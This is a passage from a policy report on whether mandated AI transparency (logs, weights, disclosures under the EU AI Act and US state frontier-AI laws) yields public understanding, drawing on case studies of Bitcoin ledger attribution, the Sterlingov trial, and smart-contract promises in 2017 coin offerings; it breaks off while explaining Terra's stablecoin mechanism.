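# Does mandated openness of AI logs and weights produce public understanding?

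## What AI transparency rules require and what counts as public understanding

A transparency mandate is a legal duty to record information or disclose it to the public, a regulator or selected researchers. Investors' losses in the Depression led the US Congress to make listed companies disclose their finances, and later rules required nutrition labels on food and safety ratings on new cars. In her 2023 essay *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Mary Graham recounts this history to ask whether disclosure rules will also work for AI. The European Union and three American states have since written transparency mandates for AI.

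Some proposals go further than any of these laws and would require developers to publish their systems' logs and weights. The theory is that people could then see what the systems do. That is a claim about what readers will learn, so researchers can test it, at least roughly, wherever comparable records are already public.

### Logs, audit trails and weights

A log is a time-stamped record, made automatically, of what a system received, did and produced. Suppose a police force runs a face-matching system on station cameras to look for missing people. An entry in its log might look like this (the example is invented):

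```
start 2028-03-14 09:12:07   end 2028-03-14 09:12:09
database: missing-persons, March 2028
input: camera 6, frame 88213
result: MATCH, record 5520, score 0.91
verified by: officer 4471, officer 2090
```

The entry's fields follow the minimum that EU law sets for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must record when each use began and ended, the database it searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A stranger can read the whole entry and still not know whether the woman in the frame was the missing woman, whether 0.91 is a high score for this system, or whether the two officers studied the picture or just clicked through.

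An outsider needs an audit trail to answer those questions, which is a set of logs complete enough for someone else to reconstruct and check what happened. Here that would probably mean the stored frame, the exact version of the database, the score at which the system declares a match, and a note of what the police found when they reached the platform. Technical logs are weakest at recording what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that current logging concentrates on inputs, outputs, timestamps, software versions and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

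Some AI systems, called agents, carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A transcript is the log of one run of an agent, with its instructions, messages, tool calls and results.

Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how an AI model turns an input into an output. Someone who has the weights can run the model and watch what it does with new inputs, but would need a log to see what it did on a past occasion. A layperson can learn almost nothing from reading the weights directly, since a large model's file is billions of unlabelled decimals. A model has open weights if anyone may download and run them, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

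### Who receives what under current law

The EU's AI Act is the law that deals directly with logs. Its logging rules cover "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in areas such as hiring, education, public services and policing, or as safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, the firms that develop a system, must keep any logs they control for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and so must deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*).

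Authorities can get access to a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, and must treat what they obtain as confidential, under the rule on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* page. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers whose systems help to decide about individuals must inform those individuals that the system is in use, but neither duty includes providing a copy of the log.

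None of this applies yet. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national oversight bodies that were behind schedule. It also exempts most systems already on the market before those dates, unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Evidence on how these logs work in practice is therefore some years off, and it will concern regulators rather than the public.

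In the United States, laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers of "frontier" models and put the heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which sets out the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, define frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the duties in Illinois, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists which state bodies receive reports. All three laws require a published safety framework, in which the company explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

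| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Open to anyone | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit |
| Sent to the state | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries |
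| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

California requires frontier AI developers to publish little information. A smaller developer's transparency report need only include a web address, contact details, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition excludes harms to individuals, such as a wrongly refused loan. Developers write these documents themselves and may redact them to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

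Incident reports mostly stay with the state. California and New York both exempt them from public-records requests, and California says this is because their contents might endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. Anonymised totals come out in a yearly report to the governor and legislators, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. On weights, the laws emphasise security rather than openness. A developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, and must report any theft of weights that leads to death or injury.

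Illinois adds a requirement for an outside auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law with earlier ones that relied on developers' own documents. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor must evaluate whether the company follows its framework and whether its internal controls work, and the company must publish a summary. The auditor is an intermediary, meaning a person, firm or program that reads a record and passes conclusions to others.

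No jurisdiction is known to require AI developers to publish their systems' logs or weights. The closest existing requirements are narrow, such as public summaries of training data and an EU database of online platforms' moderation decisions. Nobody can yet observe the effects of a general mandate, so the evidence has to come from records that are open for other reasons, such as blockchains, government spending files, drug companies' payments to doctors, and models whose developers chose to release the weights. A spending ledger is much simpler than a neural network, so if people struggle to understand the ledger, they would probably struggle with the network too. If they do understand the ledger, that is weaker evidence that they could understand the network.

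### Four steps that one can measure

"Public understanding" is so vague that almost any open record could be said to produce it. Breaking it into steps that researchers could measure separately helps.

1. People know that the record exists. A survey can establish this.
2. They can open it. Cost, file format and registration rules matter, and visits and downloads give a rough count.
3. They draw a correct conclusion from it. This needs a test with questions whose answers the researcher already knows.
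4. They can act on the conclusion, for instance by switching product, complaining, suing or voting differently.

If K is the share of people who know of the record, O the share of those who open it, C the share of openers who understand it correctly, and A the share of those who can act on it, then the share who complete all four steps is K × O × C × A. With invented but not unrealistic rates of 30%, 20%, 50% and 50%, the result is 1.5%, or 15 people in a thousand. Doubling any one rate doubles the result, and if any rate is zero, so is the result. Download counts, which publishers of open data tend to report, relate only to the second step, opening the record.

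Most of the disclosure failures Graham lists fit somewhere in this chain. Companies release information that is hard to access or understand, and busy consumers lack the time to use it or have no real alternative to switch to. She adds a failure that comes after the fourth step, when people act but the company still doesn't reduce the risk.

The fourth step also looks weak in the state laws. Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce California's SB 53, and New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. A reader who notices that a developer has broken its own published framework can do little more than alert the state or a journalist, or stop using the product.

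Few people will go through all four steps alone, so this report distinguishes direct from mediated understanding. A member of the public has direct understanding when they read the record and draw a correct conclusion from it, and mediated understanding when they learn a correct conclusion from an intermediary. Both definitions require the conclusion to be correct. If a newspaper misreads a log and a million people believe the story, the open record has helped to misinform them.

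Accountability is separate from both. It means that someone with power uses the record to correct or punish conduct, whether or not the public understands anything. The EU's logging rules are meant to support this, so an inspector could read a provider's logs and force a change without any press coverage. Accountability can also fail when the public understands a practice but nobody with authority acts. People often cite evidence of accountability to support publication, but if accountability is the goal, giving a regulator or an auditor access may be enough.

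### The case for openness, and the doubts

Jeremy Bentham made the classic argument for opening legislatures to public view in "Of Publicity", a chapter of his *Essay on Political Tactics*, written around 1791. He thought that legislators would do their duty better if they knew the public was watching, and that electors would choose with more knowledge. To answer the objection that the public is unfit to judge, he divided it into a majority with no time for politics, a group that borrows its opinions from others, and a smaller group that judges for itself on whatever information it can get. The last group will judge even when information is kept secret, but it will judge badly, and the second group will then adopt its bad opinions. The original case for publicity therefore depended on a competent minority whose conclusions could spread, and did not require most people to read anything.

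Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make a case for AI transparency in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came from a working group that California's governor convened. They start from information asymmetry, a gap in knowledge that lets one party gain at another's expense. Their example is energy companies, which did not fully share their insights into climate change with policymakers or the public. The report cites a 2024 index on which major AI developers averaged 34% for transparency about training data and 15% for transparency about their models' effects after release. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue that policy should often favour disclosure to everyone, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot technological harms.

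Bommasani and colleagues call transparency a means to an end, often insufficient without separate verification, and they accept that some information should go only to an agency or a certified auditor. They also concede that transparency's effects are hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect, which leaves rather little support for their claim that openness builds public trust.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill disputed that claim in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that deception is what damages trust, and that publication removes secrecy without removing deception. Publication may even encourage evasion, because people write more guardedly when they expect strangers to read everything they write. By this standard, one of the more valuable clauses of SB 53 is a less noticed one that forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements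 about catastrophic risk. Large developers can be fined up to a million dollars for violating it, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) doubt that looking inside an algorithmic system yields knowledge of it. A few of the ten limits they list bear directly on logs and weights. Disclosure can hide the important item among a mass of others, a snapshot goes out of date when the system changes, and visibility achieves little when observers have no power over the people they watch. Ananny and Crawford want investigators to examine the people and institutions around the code as well as the code itself. In the station example, that means asking how officers treat a match, which the log barely covers.

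Neither objection justifies secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that companies and agencies that cite trade secrets or the risk of people gaming the system may be hiding their own poor decisions. They propose disclosing different information to the people a system decides about, the wider public, and competitors. Companies and agencies can publish error rates, including differences between groups, at little risk, and suspicious patterns would then trigger further disclosure. This seems right for the face-matching system, where a monthly count of false matches would help most readers more than the log itself. Someone still has to compute the count from an audit trail, and others have to be able to check it.

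The most practical theory is "targeted transparency", which Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil (2007) developed in *Full Disclosure*. They argue that disclosure works when people get the information while making a choice they already face and can easily use it, and when the discloser notices the changed choices and responds. Their model case is Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades. Diners see a letter grade at the door and decide whether to eat there, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen. By contrast, the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced after 2001 failed because a change of colour gave ordinary people nothing in particular to do.

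This theory applies poorly to AI logs and weights, at least for ordinary people. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software was not choosing between systems. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that people cannot opt out of the effects of widely used AI on society the way they can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt. The theory is more promising for people who choose between systems for a living, such as corporate buyers, insurers and investors. Financial reporting developed in roughly that way. Graham writes that the first rules, in 1933 and 1934, lacked a standard format and left out railroads and banks, and that the system improved over decades as accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to depend on it and a series of crises pushed Congress to tighten it.

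## Bitcoin's public ledger and the companies that interpret it

Bitcoin is close to a natural experiment in complete openness. Since 2009 its network has kept a public ledger of every payment, and anyone can download all of it for free. Thousands of computers hold copies, so nobody can quietly alter old entries and no company can redact them. Police forces, banks and currency exchanges still pay specialist companies to interpret the ledger, which suggests that publishing a complete record is not enough to make people understand it.

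### What the ledger shows and leaves out

A Bitcoin address is a string of letters and digits that works a little like an account number. Whoever holds the address's private key, which is a secret number, can spend the money there. One person can hold thousands of addresses, and wallet software often creates a new one for each payment it receives. Stripped of technical detail, an entry in the ledger might look like this (the example is invented):

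```
time    2026-03-14 09:12
from    address A   0.30 bitcoin
        address B   0.25 bitcoin
to      address P   0.50 bitcoin
        address Q   0.0499 bitcoin
fee     0.0001 bitcoin
```

The entry shows which addresses paid, which received, how much moved and roughly when, but it gives no names or purpose. P might belong to a car dealer, a blackmailer, or the payer, who is moving savings. The amount of the purchase is also a guess, because Bitcoin software can't spend part of an earlier payment. It spends the whole of it and sends the remainder back to the payer as change. Q is probably the change, but the entry doesn't mark it as such.

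A bank's records have the opposite character, since the bank knows its customers' names and shows the payments to almost nobody. To get from the ledger to something like a bank record, a reader needs attribution, which means linking a blockchain address to a named person or organisation. (A blockchain is a shared ledger of the kind Bitcoin uses.)

### From one label to a whole group

Bitcoin has hundreds of millions of addresses, too many to attribute one at a time, so analysts first group them into clusters that seem to have the same owner. Their main tool is the multi-input heuristic, a rule of thumb that treats all the addresses spent from in one payment as belonging to one owner. The reasoning is that a payment from two addresses requires the private keys to both, and people rarely share their keys. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, acknowledged this privacy weakness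 in the paper that proposed the currency.

Suppose an online shop controls four addresses, A, B, C and G.

1. One payment spends from A and B. The heuristic puts A and B in a group.
2. A later payment spends from B and C. B is already in the group, so C joins it, even though A and C have never appeared in the same payment.
3. An investigator buys something small from the shop, which asks for payment at address C. The investigator now labels C with the shop's name, and the label spreads to A and B.

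A single purchase has identified three of the shop's addresses, and a purchase from a large business could identify many thousands. The heuristic has missed address G because the shop has never spent from it together with the others.

Test purchases are only one source of labels. Some owners post their addresses on websites to collect donations, victims report the addresses that thieves told them to pay, and police find lists of addresses on computers they seize. To get from an address to a person, investigators usually follow the money to an exchange that checks its customers' identities, then make a legal demand for the customer's file, so the name comes from a private record. Somebody also has to update the labels as services open, close and change their software. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the tools that crypto businesses use to comply with money-laundering rules, describes this as continuous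 manual work.

The heuristic goes wrong when two people fund one payment. Suppose the shop's owner and a friend split the cost of a computer in one payment from the shop's address C and the friend's address D. The friend had earlier made one payment from both D and another address, E. The heuristic now puts A, B, C, D and E in one group, all labelled as the shop. If the shop turns out to sell stolen goods, the friend's other payments will look like the shop's business.

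Two measures describe how well a group of addresses matches those of its real owner. Precision is the share of the group's addresses that belong to the owner. Recall is the share of the owner's addresses that the group contains.

| | Group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the joint payment | A, B, C | 3 of 3, or 1.00 | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |
| After it | A, B, C, D, E | 3 of 5, or 0.60 | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |

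The number of errors grows with the size of the groups. When one joint payment connects a group of *m* addresses to a group of *n* addresses with a different owner, the heuristic wrongly assigns *m* × *n* pairs of addresses to the same owner. For the shop and the friend, that is 3 × 2, or six pairs. For two businesses with 10,000 addresses each, it is 100 million.

To avoid this problem, analysts try to recognise joint payments before they group addresses. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) combines the usual heuristics with a machine-learning model, and one of its tests checks whether the method keeps the payers in known joint payments separate. However, a more cautious rule will also split up some addresses that do share an owner, which lowers recall.

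### How often the groups are right

Measuring precision and recall requires a list of who owned which addresses, and for most of Bitcoin's history almost no outsider had one. *SoK* notes that the field still has no standard way of measuring performance, and that much research relies on labels that themselves came from heuristics. Testing one guess against another gives little evidence that either is right. Two recent studies obtained real lists, and at first sight their results seem to disagree badly.

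*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) tested Chainalysis, the largest company that sells attribution, against records from three criminal services that police had seized. Hansa Market and Wall Street Market were illegal online markets, and BestMixer was a mixing service, which pools customers' coins to obscure where they came from. The researchers first interviewed front-line police officers about how they trace money, so that the tests would match how officers use the software. They then compared Chainalysis's results with the seized records to see which addresses overlapped, how much money flowed through them, and what role each address played in the service.

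Chainalysis identified between 24.54 and 94.85 percent of the addresses it should have linked to these services, and fewer than 0.5 percent of its attributions were false positives. Its links were almost always right, but it could miss as much as three quarters of a service's addresses. Lubbertsen and colleagues therefore call its results a reliable lower bound. A police officer investigating whether a suspect paid Hansa Market can rely much more on a link the software finds than on its failure to find one.

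The share of a service that Chainalysis finds might be a quarter or nearly all, and Lubbertsen and colleagues found that it also changes over time. If the share were always half, users could double the company's totals, but because it varies, nobody can correct a total without the seized records. The share depends heavily on whether the company has identified certain key addresses that connect the rest. When the researchers added a second analytics firm to the comparison, they found it hard to generalise from one firm's results to another's.

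Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, tested the heuristic without any company's refinements. Their lists came from European crypto businesses whose governments require them to report the addresses they control. The team calculated nine measures, and how reliable the heuristic appeared depended heavily on the measure used.

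The heuristic looked strong when the test covered only the reported addresses. It never merged two reporting businesses into one group, and it put 71 percent of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same business in the same group (a recall of 0.71). But when Müller and colleagues examined the full groups, including every other address the heuristic had added, precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44. They attribute the low precision to businesses that sat inside larger groups, and the low recall to businesses that the heuristic recovered only in part or, in some cases, hardly at all.

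The shop example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the shop had to report its addresses and the friend did not. A test restricted to reported addresses would consider only A, B, C and G. It would leave out D and E, so precision would appear perfect even though those two of the group's five addresses belong to somebody else.

Counting pairs also gives large businesses far more weight. A business with 1,000 addresses has 499,500 pairs, while nine businesses with ten addresses each have only 405 in total. A heuristic that grouped the large business perfectly and failed on all nine small ones would still score a recall of 0.999. Müller and colleagues report a milder case, in which their good result came largely from one large service. The same caution applies to the main test in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*. The test samples payments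 that involve at least two labelled addresses and checks whether the model groups those addresses correctly. It draws on about 100,000 labelled addresses and leaves out those associated with individuals, who have the most to lose from a wrong label.

The two studies found similar recall, with Müller's 0.44 well within the range that Lubbertsen and colleagues found. But they conflict on precision. One study found almost no false positives, while the other found that most of a typical group belonged to someone else.

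Most of that gap probably comes from what each team tested. Chainalysis combines several heuristics with labels its staff collect and check, and it has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing mistakes in criminal cases. The multi-input heuristic on its own has none of these safeguards. The services also differed. Investigators had studied the seized markets closely, whereas a small regulated exchange may never have attracted attention. Neither study is large, and three seized services can't establish an error rate for every service Chainalysis labels.

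The lists may also contain errors. Austria is one of the countries that make crypto businesses report their addresses, and *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) uses a register covering the 12 businesses registered there at the end of 2024. The paper treats the register as far more trustworthy than heuristic labels, but reports a small number of missing addresses that probably belonged to Austrian businesses. Omissions like these would make a heuristic look less precise than it is, because some of its correct guesses would count as mistakes. If the gaps in Müller's data are similarly small, they are unlikely to explain a precision of 0.36.

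The ledger had been public for more than fifteen years before outsiders could tell how accurately anyone was reading it. The best evidence came from seized criminal records and from a transparency mandate that sends information to a regulator. The Austrian register is so confidential that even the researchers received it with the businesses' names removed.

### *United States v. Sterlingov*

A criminal court had to decide how far to trust this kind of evidence before either study existed. Police arrested Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national, at Los Angeles airport in April 2021, and prosecutors accused him of running a mixing service called Bitcoin Fog. They counted 521,000 deposits to the service and 693,000 withdrawals. *Sterlingov Appeal*, an article by L33tz and Baydakova for a news site critical of financial surveillance, puts the government's estimate of the service's size at close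 to $336 million, of which $78 million was related to illegal online markets. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) gives $400 million. Sterlingov says he was a customer of Bitcoin Fog, not its operator.

The prosecution relied partly on Reactor, software that Chainalysis sells to investigators. American federal judges must check that expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it, using the test from the Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Among other things, they consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, whether it has a known error rate, and whether the relevant field accepts it.

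A Chainalysis witness testified that no error rate was known for Reactor, the company's software. The defence asked to examine the source code but did not get access. It also objected that the company's methods had not been peer reviewed. The jury would therefore hear conclusions drawn from a completely public ledger by a process that the defendant's experts could not fully inspect.

Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence anyway and gave his reasons in a 31-page opinion on 29 February 2024. He was "unpersuaded" by the argument about peer review and called the software "highly reliable—and, if anything, conservative" (Fortune, 2024). Some of his reasoning seemed circular to Fortune. He partly relied on the extensive use of blockchain analysis by police around the world, which shows that they find it useful but not how often it is wrong. The defence also argued, without success, that trouble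 at CipherTrace, a rival analytics firm, was exactly the fallibility it had warned about. That trouble stemmed from how CipherTrace had collected data before Mastercard bought it.

Later evidence partly supports the judge. The following year, Lubbertsen and colleagues found that Chainalysis missed many addresses but wrongly attributed very few, so its results can fairly be called "conservative". But he could not have known that at the time, and their study did not include Bitcoin Fog. Müller and colleagues are more cautious about groups that rest on the multi-input heuristic. They want prosecutors and judges to consider how much its reliability varies whenever a case might depend on it, whether to raise suspicion against someone, freeze their assets, or prove guilt at trial.

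Address groups need to be more accurate at trial than during an investigation. If an officer uses a group of addresses to decide which exchange to send a legal demand to, a wrong address wastes some time and intrudes somewhat on a stranger's privacy, but the exchange's reply will often expose the mistake. At trial, there may be no further check that would catch it.

The jury convicted Sterlingov on all counts in March 2024, and the court sentenced him to twelve and a half years. The Department of Justice attributed much of its success to the ledger, and its deputy attorney general praised the team for "painstakingly tracing bitcoin through the blockchain".

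The ledger did not contain Sterlingov's name. That came from Mt. Gox, an early exchange where he had opened an account under his own name. According to L33tz and Baydakova, a government expert showed 36 bitcoin leaving that account for an outside address, which his chart labelled with a question mark. The expert then traced the money through several more steps to Bitcoin Fog. The defence disputed this tracing. Coins that pass through several addresses may have changed owners on the way, and the ledger does not record whether they did.

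Other evidence came from login records rather than Bitcoin's ledger. The same internet address had been used to log in to an account in Sterlingov's name and, about a minute apart, to accounts that had dealt with Bitcoin Fog. An expert testified that this was "likely" the same person. Defence experts suggested that the address belonged to a service shared by many users. At the appeal hearing in May 2026, most of the argument concerned whether a court in Washington had jurisdiction, but one judge pressed the government hard on the word "likely". The judge said that "likely" is a comparison, so the expert should have been able to say how often such overlaps happen by chance, and the record contained no such figure.

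This criticism concerned the logins, not Reactor. Still, a jury faces the same difficulty whether the base rate or the error rate is missing, because an expert can list suspicious facts but cannot say how often innocent people would match them.

The appeals court upheld the conviction later that year. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence reliable enough to link Sterlingov to the service, and that the government had sufficiently connected his conduct to Washington. The ruling settles whether the jury could hear the evidence, but it doesn't provide the error rate that Chainalysis lacked.

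### Who pays for the labels

Chainalysis was founded in 2014, and investors valued it at $8.6 billion in 2022. Its competitors include Elliptic and TRM Labs. Lubbertsen and colleagues describe two main groups of users, police forces and compliance staff at financial businesses. Police use the software to solve crimes. Exchanges and banks use it to show regulators that they screen out criminal money, and their software assigns a risk score to a deposit as it arrives. Academics sometimes depend on the same companies, as did researchers who studied the 2022 collapse of the Terra currency.

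The people the labels describe are not the analytics firms' customers and generally don't see the labels. Suppose an exchange freezes someone's account because the software has linked their deposit to a theft. The account holder can look up the payment on the public ledger in seconds, but the label that caused the freeze is the analytics firm's property, and the exchange may tell them little about it. If the exchange has filed a report of suspicious activity, American law forbids it to tell the customer about the report. The account holder from the earlier example, who once split the cost of a computer with a friend, would have no obvious way to discover what had gone wrong.

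The companies' customers also have some choice in how they present the results. Suppose an exchange receives $10 billion in a year, of which $100 million, or 1 percent, comes from criminal services. If the analytics firm has labelled only a quarter of those services' addresses, the exchange can truthfully report that the firm's data links 0.25 percent of its deposits to crime. With 95 percent coverage, the figure would be 0.95 percent. Lubbertsen and colleagues found that real coverage varied about that much between services. A newspaper that printed the lower figure without calling it a minimum would mislead its readers about the exchange, and they could not check the figure against the ledger without the labels.

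### What the open ledger has achieved

American police have repeatedly traced bitcoin to the people who stole or extorted it, and have recovered some of it. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim, sometimes made by the industry's critics, that tracing is guesswork. In 2021 a ransomware gang shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern United States. The FBI traced part of the ransom through the public ledger and recovered 63.7 bitcoin, then worth about $2.3 million. The following year the Justice Department seized about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.6 billion, from the 2016 theft at the exchange Bitfinex. Investigators could still trace them years later because the ledger keeps every entry. In Sterlingov's case, the Justice Department announced hundreds of millions of dollars in financial sanctions, although an order to pay doesn't mean the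 money has been recovered.

These cases are evidence of accountability. A public ledger gave investigators a trail they could start following without any bank's permission, and courts then punished people or returned the money. But the police, unlike other readers of the ledger, could also compel exchanges to identify customers, search homes and computers, and seize private keys.

Readers without those powers can still use free websites called block explorers, which show every payment an address has made or received. Some also display labels contributed by users. Researchers use such labels from Etherscan, an explorer for Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, to train software that detects fraud, though *SoK* warns that labels of this kind are noisy. Outsiders can also use tools built by academics, such as GraphSense, an open-source program that Bernhard Haslhofer, one of Müller's co-authors,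 helped to develop. It groups addresses with the multi-input heuristic, the method that Müller and colleagues tested, but does not include the checked labels that Chainalysis customers pay for.

AI may reduce the skill that tracing requires. In *AMLBench* (2026), an AI agent started with a few clues in each of 24 real cases and, in the median case, found about two thirds of the relevant transfers.

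A few independent investigators reach a large audience. The best known is ZachXBT, a pseudonymous researcher who traces thefts and scams and posts the results on social media. In September 2024 he described how thieves had taken more than $230 million in bitcoin from a single victim, and American prosecutors charged two men that same month. People who read his posts could learn what had happened without examining the ledger themselves. Bentham relied on this kind of indirect understanding, in which a competent minority informs everyone else.

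Investigators who publish in this way usually list the addresses and payments behind their conclusions. Readers can look up each payment and confirm that the money moved as described. It is harder to confirm that the thief controlled the final address, since the evidence may be a leaked chat or a tip from an exchange. A reader told only that Chainalysis has linked an address to a crime cannot check the grouping of addresses or the label.

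## Open contract code and the collapse of Terra

Bitcoin's ledger records past payments. Ethereum and similar blockchains also publish the rules for future payments, in programs known as smart contracts, so a careful buyer could check what will happen to their money before sending it. Buyers had a strong reason to check during the boom in token sales in 2017. In 2022, depositors on the Terra blockchain could see others withdrawing while there was still time to withdraw their own money. Most people seem to have gained little from the open record in either case, though it is harder to establish why the record didn't help them than to establish that they lost money.

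### Code that holds money

A smart contract is a published program that holds money and moves it by fixed rules. Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, explain the idea with a vending machine, which was also the model for Nick Szabo, the cryptographer who introduced it. The machine hands over a can when it receives the right coin and needs no shopkeeper. Here is a simplified contract that stops a company's founder from selling their tokens for a year (an invented example):

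```
held for founder:   1,000,000 tokens
unlock date:        2018-09-01

when the founder asks for the tokens:
    before the unlock date    refuse
    on or after that date     send all 1,000,000
```

Once the contract is on the blockchain, the network's computers enforce the date regardless of what the founder wants. But these lines could still mislead someone who read nothing else. Code hundreds of lines further down might let the founder replace the whole contract, or the founder might hold a second batch of tokens that no contract locks. To be sure the founder can't sell, a reader has to check all the code and understand how its parts interact.

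An initial coin offering raises money by selling tokens for use on a network that the founders usually have not built yet. By one estimate, 453 offerings raised $6.58 billion in 2017. Buyers faced the risk that founders would create extra tokens, making everyone else's worth less, or sell their own and leave. Founders therefore promised to cap the supply, to destroy ("burn") some tokens, or to lock up their own share for a time ("vesting"). Enthusiasts argued that code would enforce such promises better than the law.

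### Promises missing from the code

Cohney and colleagues examined 50 of the largest coin offerings of 2017, which together raised about $2.6 billion. They collected the promises each seller had made in its white paper, sale terms and website, then checked function by function which ones the code enforced. A typical project had 500 to 1,000 lines of code. They could do this check for 45 of the 50. Four of the others had key code that was readable only by machines or sat behind contracts pointing elsewhere, and one had released no code.

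| Promise to buyers | Projects that made it | Projects whose code did not enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on supply | 40 | 11 |
| Burning of tokens | 19 | 7 |
| Lock-up of founders' tokens | 36 | 25 |

Twelve of the 50 projects had code that let someone change the contract after the sale, and eight of those did not disclose this to buyers. At Monaco, one of the 12, token holders had three days to opt out of a change, and the contract treated silence as consent. Of the 49 projects that the researchers could score, 35 had at least one mismatch between what the seller disclosed and what the code did.

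One of the stranger mismatches was at Paragon, which sold a currency for the cannabis industry. Its white paper described a transaction fee of five billionths of a dollar. When the researchers modelled the code, they found that each transfer took about one six-billionth of the token supply. The contract sent half of that to its owner and destroyed the other half, so enough transfers would use up the currency. An outside auditor had certified that the code had no major flaws, but noted that the fee "should be made clear".

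A promise can still be kept, however, when no code enforces it. Kik, a messaging company, used code to enforce the gradual release of its own 30 percent of the tokens. A foundation received another 60 percent, but the researchers found no code enforcing the detailed release schedule that Kik had published for that share. The foundation might have followed the schedule anyway, but buyers would have had to trust it to do so, and smart contracts were supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

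### Whether buyers read the code

Cohney and colleagues conclude that "no one reads smart contracts". They did not ask any buyers, so their evidence is indirect, and the best of it concerns prices. Robert Bartlett, a law professor, used their data to follow the tokens' returns from September 2017 to the end of 2018. Tokens whose sellers had promised a lock-up or a supply limit did better than tokens whose sellers hadn't, but enforcing the promise in code made no consistent difference to returns. Buyers apparently valued the promise and ignored whether the code enforced it.

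This test is suggestive but fairly weak. Only 11 projects had coded the lock-up they promised, while 25 had not, and all the tokens rose and fell with bitcoin, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Buyers might also have read the code and decided that the founders' reputation or the threat of a lawsuit protected them well enough. Cohney and colleagues raise that possibility and acknowledge that they may have overlooked some code.

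Few buyers could have learned about the gaps from an intermediary either. Of the five most popular English-language sites that rated offerings, only one mentioned smart contracts in its method, and it rarely if ever analysed any. Many rating sites charged the projects they rated, at prices up to $20,000. The auditors whom sellers hired checked the code for weaknesses that hackers could exploit but did not compare it with the sales documents. Police forces and banks pay for labels on Bitcoin addresses because they need to know who owns them, but in the token market the sellers paid for much of the analysis and had little reason to want it to be thorough.

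### Terra's peg and its 19.5 percent deposits

Terraform Labs, which Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded in 2018, built the Terra blockchain around two currencies, LUNA and UST. LUNA's price could move freely. UST was a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar. The issuers of the largest stablecoins hold dollars or government debt in reserve, but UST relied on a smart contract that would swap one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, or the reverse.

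Suppose UST slips to 80 cents while LUNA trades at $10. A trader can buy one UST, swap it for 0.1 LUNA and sell that for a dollar, making 20 cents before fees. Enough of these purchases should push UST back to a dollar. But each swap also creates LUNA, and the amount depends on LUNA's price:

new LUNA = UST swapped ÷ price of LUNA

Swapping a million UST creates 100,000 LUNA when LUNA trades at $10, but a billion when it trades at a tenth of a cent. If LUNA's owners expect many new coins, they will want to sell first, which lowers the price, so each later swap creates even more LUNA.

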